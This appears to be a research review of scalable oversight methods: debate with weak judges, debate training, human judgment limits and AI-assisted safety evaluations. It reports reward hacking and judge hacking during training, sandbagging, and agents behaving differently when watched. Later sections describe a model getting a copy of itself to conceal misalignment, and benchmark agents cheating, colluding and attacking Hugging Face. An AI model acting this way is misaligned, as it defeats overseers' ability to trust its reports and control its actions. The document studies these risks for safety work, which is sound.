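In a later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added three mathematics pairings and reported an improvement over consultancy on five of the eight pairings. The table gives macro-F1 for three kinds of evidence the judge might see.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Full debate |
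|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
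| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, the proposer's defence made every judge perform worse. The gpt-oss pairing counts as a success because debate beat consultancy by six points, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate clearly helped on logic and with the stronger code pairing, and helped more modestly with one mathematics pairing.

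A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 is higher for judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with results for ordinary accuracy, which debate raised by about 11 points on both logic pairings and 8 on the stronger code pairing. The gains in mathematics were smaller, at 2.5 points for the stronger Qwen pairing and 5 for gpt-oss. Debate therefore helped on both measures, though by different amounts.

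There is stronger reason to doubt that the successful judges really check. Elasky and colleagues measured checking only in cases where the judge was right. In the later version, they report that the stronger Qwen judge's recall on code, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge is probably often just approving the critic's opinion. If so, the method works because the critic is good at the task and usually honest, which an evaluator cannot assume of a system she is trying to oversee.

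In the successful pairings, a solution and one critique helped the judge as much as a full debate with rebuttals. The 2024 Google DeepMind team had similarly found that three rounds of debate were no better than one.

### AI judges on questions of fact

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debates that had helped people. The table gives the accuracy of six judges.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
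|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little, and the debater with the false statement had many chances to mislead them. But this does not fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 rose and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from almost the same starting level.

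The debates also differed from Elasky and colleagues' experiments because one debater always had to defend a falsehood, whereas the critic in those experiments could agree with a correct solution. Elasky and colleagues' judges could also work through a program or a puzzle themselves, but a judge who reads two accounts of American aviation policy in the 1970s has no similar way to check which is true.

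Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. These results are weak evidence about prejudiced judges, because a model that keeps its assigned belief may be following its instructions.

### When the models are allowed to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced debate with a method borrowed from mediation. Two strong models that gave different answers to a question look for the crux, the claim or step their disagreement depends on. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

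The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate, averaged over two pairs of strong models, two judges and three question sets. Disagreement resolution did better in ten of the twelve combinations.

The judge contributed very little to this result. In one check, GPT-4o-mini as the judge accepted the models' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases in which they agreed. Always copying the more accurate model would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than disagreement resolution did. A judge that saw both models' separate arguments, without any exchange between them, scored 57.0%. Debate scored 49.2%, which is what we would expect from picking one of the two answers at random.

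Jiang and colleagues' method is mainly a way for two strong models to combine their knowledge, and the judge confirms the outcome. The researchers assume the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They say debate and their own method are about equally vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. Even honest models can talk each other into the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, and the judge would then accept that answer.

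Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that this tendency grows with capability. Elasky and colleagues only tested pairs from the same model family, such as two versions of Qwen, and they warn that judge and critic may have had the same weaknesses. If neither model can think of an objection, the judge never considers it. Pairing related models could also help, since a judge might understand a related model's arguments better than an unrelated model's.

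Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that variety can help. When seven judges of mixed types discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did so, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be due to chance. Among the copies, outnumbered judges whom the researchers had given the right belief abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong belief switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the corresponding rates were 11.1% for abandoning the correct answer and 27.8% for switching to it.

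### Training with debate

None of the experiments above used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training puts much more pressure on the judge, because a model that produces thousands of solutions and is trained on each verdict will gradually learn what the judge wrongly accepts. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without doing the task better.

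Kenton and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, studied debate training with mathematics problems at about the level of a difficult high-school competition. They knew the answers but did not use them in the training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which stayed unchanged. At first the two models were about equally good at the problems, but the larger one soon became better than the judge.

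The debate training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote a solution.
2. The same model, now playing the critic, wrote a short critique of it.
3. The judge read both and decided eight times, independently, whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts, and the critic's reward was the rest.
5. The model learned from its results in both roles.

If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues compared this method with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on the true answers.

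Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers, but that is only about two percentage points. As training continued, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, whereas without a critic it fell while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the two points.

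Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or a critic into its solutions. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and later in almost all. Meanwhile, the judge became less careful, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Debate prevented this kind of hacking, but the solver still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

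The critic could hack the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

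Instructions had little influence on how the critic behaved after training. A critic prompted to confirm correct solutions and mention only important flaws often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It learned to complain about ambiguous wording, just as a critic with an adversarial prompt did. Training also overrode instructions in a beneficial way. When researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it still learned to solve the problems about as well as before.

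A weaker judge made the critic more dishonest. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their debaters, and rebuttals may matter more once a critic has learned to bluff.

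In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether or not the solution was correct. The critic learned only slowly. The same model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge. This fits Elasky and colleagues' view that a good critic is useful only if the judge can use its findings.

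Slower learning may account for some of the delay in hacking, because debate training used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch went towards improving solutions. Training the critic does seem to matter, since early trials with a critic that did not learn were no better than trials without a critic.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and got a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. The model Wells and colleagues used, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, could already solve most of their easier problems and judge most solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long the model could reason, which left it something to learn. Kenton and colleagues used more capable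 models and problems that were still hard for those models. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but in both, critics found ways to exploit the judge.

Tests on mathematics may also overstate how well debate works, because a judge can sometimes check an objection by calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect in fields without definite answers. They have not yet tested debate training on tasks in those fields, such as the research plan in the opening example.

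### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels examples as well as it can, without help from debate or critique, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers hope the stronger model already has most of the relevant knowledge and will learn the task itself instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, which is

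(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the student's score when it is trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and a student trained on true labels scores 80%, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI systems improve such methods. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace and a vague starting direction. They shared a forum and could submit their methods to a server for scoring. Anthropic notes that this problem has a measurable outcome, unlike most alignment research today.

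The online summary *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that automated researchers closed 0.97 of the gap after five days, compared with 0.23 for human researchers after seven. These scores came from small Qwen models. When Anthropic tried one of their methods on Claude Sonnet with its production training system, the improvement was half a point and not statistically significant. The automated researchers may have found methods that suited the models and data on which they were scored. The same could happen to an oversight protocol tuned on one pair of models, so a developer would need to test it again on the models they intend to supervise.

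## Whether these methods still rest on human judgment

A developer who lets an AI model judge debates still has to decide what the model should reward and whether to trust its verdicts. A sceptic could conclude from this that scalable oversight fails at its own task. If people cannot judge a system's work, a method that ends with a person's verdict seems to leave them with the same problem, divided into smaller parts.

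Suppose the company in the opening example holds a debate about the research plan. The debate narrows to whether one experiment measured deception or something easier to measure, and the evaluator has to answer. Before the debate began, somebody had to decide what counts as deceiving a user and how large an increase would be unacceptable. The company also needs a reason to believe that such debates usually end with the right verdict. People therefore judge small factual questions, decide on values and definitions, and provide grounds for trusting the protocol. We have to ask separately whether each kind of dependence on people is a defect, because they can be wrong about an experiment, while the decision about which risks to accept is theirs to make.

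### How little the judge has to read

The methods' defenders intend to keep relying on human judgment. AISI describes the idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". Its list of open problems draws on *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which calls for psychologists, economists and other social scientists to run careful experiments on the human side of alignment. Such experiments would be pointless if the methods worked regardless of how badly people judged.

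Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how small the human contribution could be. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no entries) that a judge must inspect, in the debate or the original input, to decide every debate about it correctly when the honest side plays well. Their basic protocol covers any computation built from gates, simple logical operations that each turn two bits into one. As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes down every step, here the output of each gate, and Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of a gate he says is wrong. The judge reads that number and checks only that gate's output against its two inputs.

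For a computation with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for about a million gates and 33 for about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the judge's rule for deciding is long, Alice carries it out for the judge, and Bob points to any step she got wrong.

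The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also assumes the judge is a program that never misreads a bit. In the example with a million gates, 20 of the 23 bits only locate the gate to check, and the verdict depends on the other three. If a person misreads one of those three, the wrong debater may win. Relying on fewer human judgments therefore makes each one more important.

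This matters less for a logic gate than for a question such as whether an experiment measured deception. Li and colleagues advise being suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step and is very sensitive to single pieces of evidence. The defenders' reply is sound if people answer the remaining questions well, so we need to know how well they answer them when a capable system is trying to mislead them.

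### Debates with manipulative speeches

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with detective puzzles that have a known solution. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave three speeches, in which it introduced the case, argued for its accusation and replied to the other side. The researchers told both sides not to invent facts.

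A model then rewrote one side's argument and reply using one of four techniques: long-windedness, technical jargon, logical fallacies such as the false dilemma, or anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to whatever they heard first. The manipulated side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, which separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Four stories produced 68 debates, four of them without manipulation.

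The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. Overall, the manipulative techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67% of verdicts when it was the manipulative side and 50% when its opponent was. The 8.6 points are about half of this gap.

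No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for long-windedness, and the study had too few judges per technique to rank them. The long-winded speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which may account for part of their effect.

The opponent kept its speeches from the original debate, so it never responded to the manipulation. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, the opponent could win by pointing out the false dilemma, which might remove some or all of the effect. The result is therefore better evidence that unchallenged rhetoric sways people than that debate fails to correct for it.

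Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates with six AI judges, keeping only those in which the manipulation moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This screening probably makes the effect larger than typical rhetoric of the same kind would produce. But training selects arguments in a similar way, since debaters learn to repeat arguments that win.

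The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have made them less likely to be swayed by it. However, they identified the side only after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges in the study were also right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this difference, which is much larger than the effect of the techniques, as an effect of speaking order. But the culprit's accuser spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference may only mean that the first two stories were easier to solve.

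A more promising finding for protocol design is that people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, as some courts do with checklists, but have not tested whether this makes judges more accurate.

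### Judges who expect the system to be right

An evaluator can also go wrong without being manipulated, because she knows the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues examined this risk in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), starting with the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages.

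Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole improvement. If the participants' unaided score of 57% came from knowing some answers and guessing the rest from four options, they knew about 43% of the answers. Copying a model that was right 65.6% of the time on the remaining questions would have brought them to about 80%, above the 75% they achieved. The model was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard, so copying would have brought them to less than 80%. Even so, participants could have beaten both their own unaided score and the model's without catching any of its mistakes.

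The message counts do not prove that this happened, since people would also ask more about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear in the story task, where participants had too little time to learn many answers themselves. But the strategy fails as models improve, because once a model knows everything its supervisor knows, copying it on all the remaining questions means accepting all of its mistakes.

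In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time on difficult two-option questions. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each option were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw a long answer by GPT-4 and could research it online. Half of them also received a list of questions from the same model, meant to help them check its answer.

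The list gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. They may have mainly looked for confirmation, or they may have found sources that seemed to support a wrong answer and lacked the expertise to see why the sources did not support it.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple protocols and that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Nobody in the main experiment argued against the model. The experiment still shows that plenty of time and access to good information may not be enough for a judge who lacks expertise.

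### Steering a debate towards a blind spot

A judge with high average accuracy can still pick the wrong winner in a debate. Suppose she misjudges one step in a thousand, so she would be right about a randomly chosen step 99.9% of the time. If one debater, Alice, needs only one false step to support her answer, she can look for an argument whose false step the judge will accept. If Alice finds one, her opponent, Bob, can lose even if he identifies the exact step that is false.

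*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) describes this danger as debaters steering arguments towards the judge's cognitive blind spots. Researchers call it judge hacking when a system wins by exploiting a judge's predictable errors. Kenton and colleagues saw AI judges hacked during training, and a debater trained on human verdicts would have the same incentive.

Errors that the same person, or most people, would make again are more dangerous than random ones, because Alice can plan to exploit them. If a tired judge misreads one step in a thousand, but a different one each time, no argument reliably fools her.

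Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury. This helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, as the gains from voting in Carro and colleagues' experiment suggest. But a jury can amplify a bias that its members share, and a dishonest debater would look for false arguments that exploit it. If 70% of people would accept a particular false argument, a single randomly chosen juror would accept it 70% of the time, while the majority of a randomly chosen jury would accept it 78% of the time with three jurors and 92% of the time with eleven.

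When AI jurors share the same errors, a jury can be little better than a single model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of Qwen3 models on one test. Increasing the jury from one copy of a small model to five raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model outperformed the whole panel because the majority vote diluted its judgment with votes that largely repeated one another. People probably vary more than copies of a model do. But Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the experiment measured judges' average performance rather than their performance against a debater that can search for the claims most likely to fool them.

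### What repeated checks can remove

The same limit applies when one person checks a claim several times. Suppose a false claim has a 30% chance of passing a single check. If the checks are independent, its chance of passing all five of five checks is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But if 10% of false claims pass every check and the average pass rate for one check is still 30%, the remaining false claims must pass a single check about 22% of the time.

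| Number of checks | False claims that pass, independent checks | False claims that pass, 10% fool every check | True claims that pass, 5% chance of wrongly failing each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 95% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% | 60% |

If the checks share errors, at least 10% of false claims pass however many checks the person makes. Going from five checks to ten catches almost no additional false claims but rejects many more true ones. The 10% is also an average over false claims that nobody chose with the checks in mind. If a system learns which false claims fool every check and makes only those, all of its false claims will pass.

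For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' model of human checking requires a limit on how often a check passes a false claim, instead of relying on averages. The limit must hold for every false claim, whatever the AI system has said so far, but the checks need not be independent. In the example above, some false claims fool every check, so their limit is 100% and no number of checks would give a guarantee.

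Whoever uses the model has to supply these limits and justify them for the task, along with a limit on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. She picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and compares it with fixed records of speakers and rooms. If at least one requirement is violated, she has at least a 1/*J* chance of picking a violated one, however well the AI system argues.

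The guarantee can still require many checks. If one of 200 requirements were violated, she would need about 600 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so she would do better to go through all 200. If 20 were violated, 29 random checks would be enough.

Such a limit is harder to find when the question is whether an experiment measured deception. The evaluator could ask the system five different questions about the experiment, but if she misunderstands what the experiment measured, that misunderstanding may affect all five checks. Zhang and colleagues do not count clarifying questions as evidence, although the answers may help her choose a better check.

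### Letting software check the proof

In mathematics, software can check proofs in place of people. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Fatigue and jargon don't affect the check, and a proof of a million steps needs no more human attention than a proof of ten. Unlike debate, this method doesn't require a person to judge even the last small step.

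This may become more useful as AI systems take on harder mathematics. Liu and colleagues point to OpenAI's reported solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. They add that judging scientific explanations and new hypotheses often takes more than checking a final answer.

Even when a proof assistant accepts a proof, people have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by two. It can be stated as the claim that for every number *n*, there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the translator leaves out "greater than *n*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*. The software would correctly accept a one-line proof, and a careless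 reader might think the model had solved a famous problem.

Zhang and colleagues note the same risk for a system that turns informal proofs into formal ones. People still gain a great deal, because reading a statement is usually much easier than reading a 50-page proof. But a short statement may rest on a long chain of definitions, any of which could be wrong. People can test a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it, such as that 2 is prime and 1 is not, but a definition that passes may still be wrong in a case nobody thought of.

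Formal proof would help the evaluator with only part of the research plan. Software could verify a theorem about the training algorithm, but the plan's conclusion is about how a trained model will behave towards its users. That conclusion depends on experiments and on what the company means by deception.

### Deciding what to ask for

Whether a model deceives a user by leaving out something she would want to know depends on how deception is defined. A company could define it as stating a falsehood, so that a research plan with such an omission would not be deceptive for that reason alone. Under a broader definition, the same plan might be unacceptable. A debate could establish how the model would behave and whether that behaviour counts as deception under each definition, but someone would still have to choose the definition.

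Li and colleagues' protocol relies on human judgment because everyone must agree at the start on how the answers to subclaims combine. For example, they might agree that a statistical assumption is justified if a majority of correct, published papers support it. The protocol can then catch Alice if she lies about the papers, but it cannot show that majority support is the right standard, and a different standard might reverse the result. Li and colleagues require only that people can easily verify that the rule for combining answers gives the right result when the subclaims are answered correctly.

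They also describe an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. Its instructions are unlikely to include a rule against calculating hundreds of statistics about different groups and then writing up the most surprising one. A human researcher would be expected to know not to do this. In a debate about whether the agent followed its instructions, a judge who isn't told of this requirement could correctly decide that it did, without considering whether it met the requirement.

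Dependence on human judgment is appropriate when the decision is about what people want or which risks they will accept. A protocol that made those decisions for them would be solving a different problem. Some philosophers believe that value questions have right answers, which a more capable reasoner might be better at finding. Even if they are correct, people would need a reason to accept the reasoner's answers and would have to decide whether to act on them.

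People can still make these decisions badly. They may not understand the consequences of a definition, or a persuasive system may lead them to choose one that favors the system. In Liu and colleagues' study, the end of each detective story revealed who was guilty, so the researchers could tell when rhetoric had misled a judge. No comparable answer exists for how much risk a company should accept or which fairness measure an auditor should choose. Zhang and colleagues' model excludes statements without a definite truth value, so its guarantees do not cover these decisions.

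AI assistance is still useful here if it keeps the factual part of a decision separate from the evaluator's judgment. An assistant could show her ten conversations that the two definitions of deception classify differently, so that she sees what each permits before she chooses. A second system could look for important cases that the first left out.

### Reasons to trust the protocol

Before relying on a verdict, the company needs reason to believe that the protocol works. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They argue that debate would reward the right behaviour given good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and assurance that training explores enough possible strategies. They think this, along with continued training during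 use, would be enough for settings in which no single mistake would do great harm.

Human judgment thus appears in the safety case as an assumption. Irving (2025) discusses how to weaken that assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He treats the ideal judgment as a tree of reasoning too large to carry out in full, with people answering the questions at the bottom. Designers can choose when to consult people, how to train them and whether to include counterarguments, and a better design might tolerate some systematic errors. This remedy is partial and needs an assumption about how common these errors are, which Irving represents by ε. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how Irving would choose ε.

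To decide whether debate is reliable, the judge needs evidence from outside the protocol, such as theorems that other people have checked and tests on questions with known answers. The company could not settle the question by holding a debate about it, because if the judge has a blind spot, it may affect that verdict too.

Tests can provide strong evidence about ordinary error rates. If a protocol gives the right verdict on all of 300 randomly chosen questions, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 questions and no mistakes. These calculations assume that the test questions resemble the ones the company will use the protocol for. The evaluator has to judge whether they do, and she has the least evidence for that judgment when no expert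 can answer the new questions.

People have to make this judgment, but relying on them becomes a defect if the company treats a good test score as a guarantee against a system that is looking for the judge's mistakes. The company could make the test more informative by rewarding a debater for winning with false answers and measuring how often it succeeds. If the debater rarely succeeds, the judge's score is better evidence than the same score against an honest debater, though a more capable system might still find an argument that this one missed.

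## What the methods could add to safety evaluations

Suppose the company in the opening example wants an AI agent to carry out research plans on its own. The company first needs to know whether the agent would falsify results to make its work look better. The evaluator gives the agent a research task in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems. Three days later, she has the agent's results and a record of 10,000 actions, including the commands it ran, the files it changed and the reasoning it wrote.

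Her evaluation has four steps. She chooses a threat and a task that could reveal it, tries to elicit the behaviour, grades the record, and infers how risky it would be to use the agent for real work. Most of the experiments described so far tested whether a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is similar to grading. There is much less evidence about the other steps.

### Choosing the threat and the task

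The evaluator can start by breaking the threat into parts. The agent could alter the data, edit the program that calculates the score, repeat an experiment until chance produces a good result, or describe the outcome misleadingly. For each method, she can ask what access the agent would need and what traces it would leave in the record. A second model can then look for methods missing from her list, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggested using one agent to find omissions in another agent's breakdown.

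She can assess each suggestion separately, and a useless one wastes only a few minutes of her time. But neither she nor the critic can confirm that the list is complete. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques help people notice flaws in summaries. This supports using critiques here only indirectly, because a list of threats has no source text to check it against, as a summary does.

Critics could also check whether the tasks work as intended. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through a specified vulnerability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the benchmark's developers estimate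 that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many found a way to communicate with each other. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A model can show that such a task is possible by solving it, and a judge can check the solution by running it. Showing that a task is impossible is usually harder, so a review would probably have missed some of the faulty tasks. But the faulty tasks showed how the agents behave when they cannot succeed honestly. An evaluator might include a few impossible tasks on purpose, if she can contain the agents.

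### Eliciting the behaviour

AI systems can help an evaluator test a model in far more situations than she could write herself. Transformer reports that Anthropic has built "alignment auditing" agents, which design evaluations, try to provoke bad behaviour and run open-ended investigations of new models, though with many limitations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests whether the containment holds, but not whether a model would try to escape without being told to.

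More situations help only if one of them brings out the behaviour. Suppose that agent A never falsifies results, and agent B does so only when it believes that nobody will read the record. During the test, both expect someone to read it, and both produce the same 10,000 actions. In terms of probability,

P(B | record) / P(A | record) = P(B) / P(A) × P(record | B) / P(record | A).

Both agents were equally likely to produce this record, so the last ratio is 1, and the odds that the evaluator is dealing with agent B are the same as before the test. A more capable judge, a panel of critics or a debate would not change this, because they would all examine the same record.

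Real records may contain clues, such as the agent writing that it suspects a test. The two records would then differ and a better reader could notice, but a model can also recognise a test without writing it down. OpenAI has recommended that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds for blocking, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

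Rare behaviour causes a similar problem even if the agent isn't hiding anything. If an agent falsifies one result in 10,000 at random, a test of 1,000 results has less than a 10% chance of containing even one falsified result. So even a perfect judge would most likely find nothing wrong. If the company then used the agent to produce a million results, about 100 would be falsified.

Capability tests have the same weakness, because a model may underperform on purpose. In a 2024 sketch of safety cases, Anthropic imagined developers who could not rule out that their model was able to do this or to undermine the systems monitoring it. If such a model scored low, it might lack the ability being tested or be hiding it.

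Finding fewer faults can be a bad sign. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and saw it cheat and conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so visible, since this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR concluded that a traditional evaluation before release cannot show whether a model has become safer or only better at hiding its faults, and that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

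OpenAI has since given outsiders some of this access. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, as reported by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
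- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the second claim is about behaviour during testing. Checking the others requires training data, records of internal use and information about the monitoring systems. This evidence could reveal a difference between agents A and B that a test would miss. A debate might help Apollo interpret it, but someone has to collect it first.

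### Grading the record

If the evaluator spent one minute on each of the 10,000 actions, reading the record would take her about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. She could divide it into 100 stretches of 100 actions and have a model examine each. But if the agent copied the test answers into a file at action 212, renamed the file at action 4,050 and used it at action 9,300, no single stretch would look suspicious. She could also split the record by subject, for example by having a model trace every file that affected the final score.

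A critic could instead search the whole record for suspicious actions. Suppose five of the 10,000 actions are part of a falsification, and the critic flags each of those with 90% probability and each harmless action with 1% probability. It would flag four or five bad actions and about 100 harmless ones. Most of the alarms would be false, but reading about 105 actions is much easier than reading all 10,000.

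A debate could help the evaluator sort through the agent's actions. One model, the critic, might point out that the agent edited the scoring program at action 6,412. A second model might reply that the instructions allowed the agent to fix crashes, and the critic might answer that the edit also removes every failed run from the average. The evaluator can then read the edit to check this claim. Debate saves her a great deal of time, but she still has to understand the program.

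#### From code critics to monitoring

Early work on AI-assisted grading dealt with much shorter outputs. Saunders and colleagues tested critiques of summaries, and then in 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI studied critiques of model-written code. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the two studies, the critiques helped people find flaws, but critics can invent problems.

By late 2026, OpenAI was using AI models to review whole records of agents' behaviour. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to intervene. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations,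 as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

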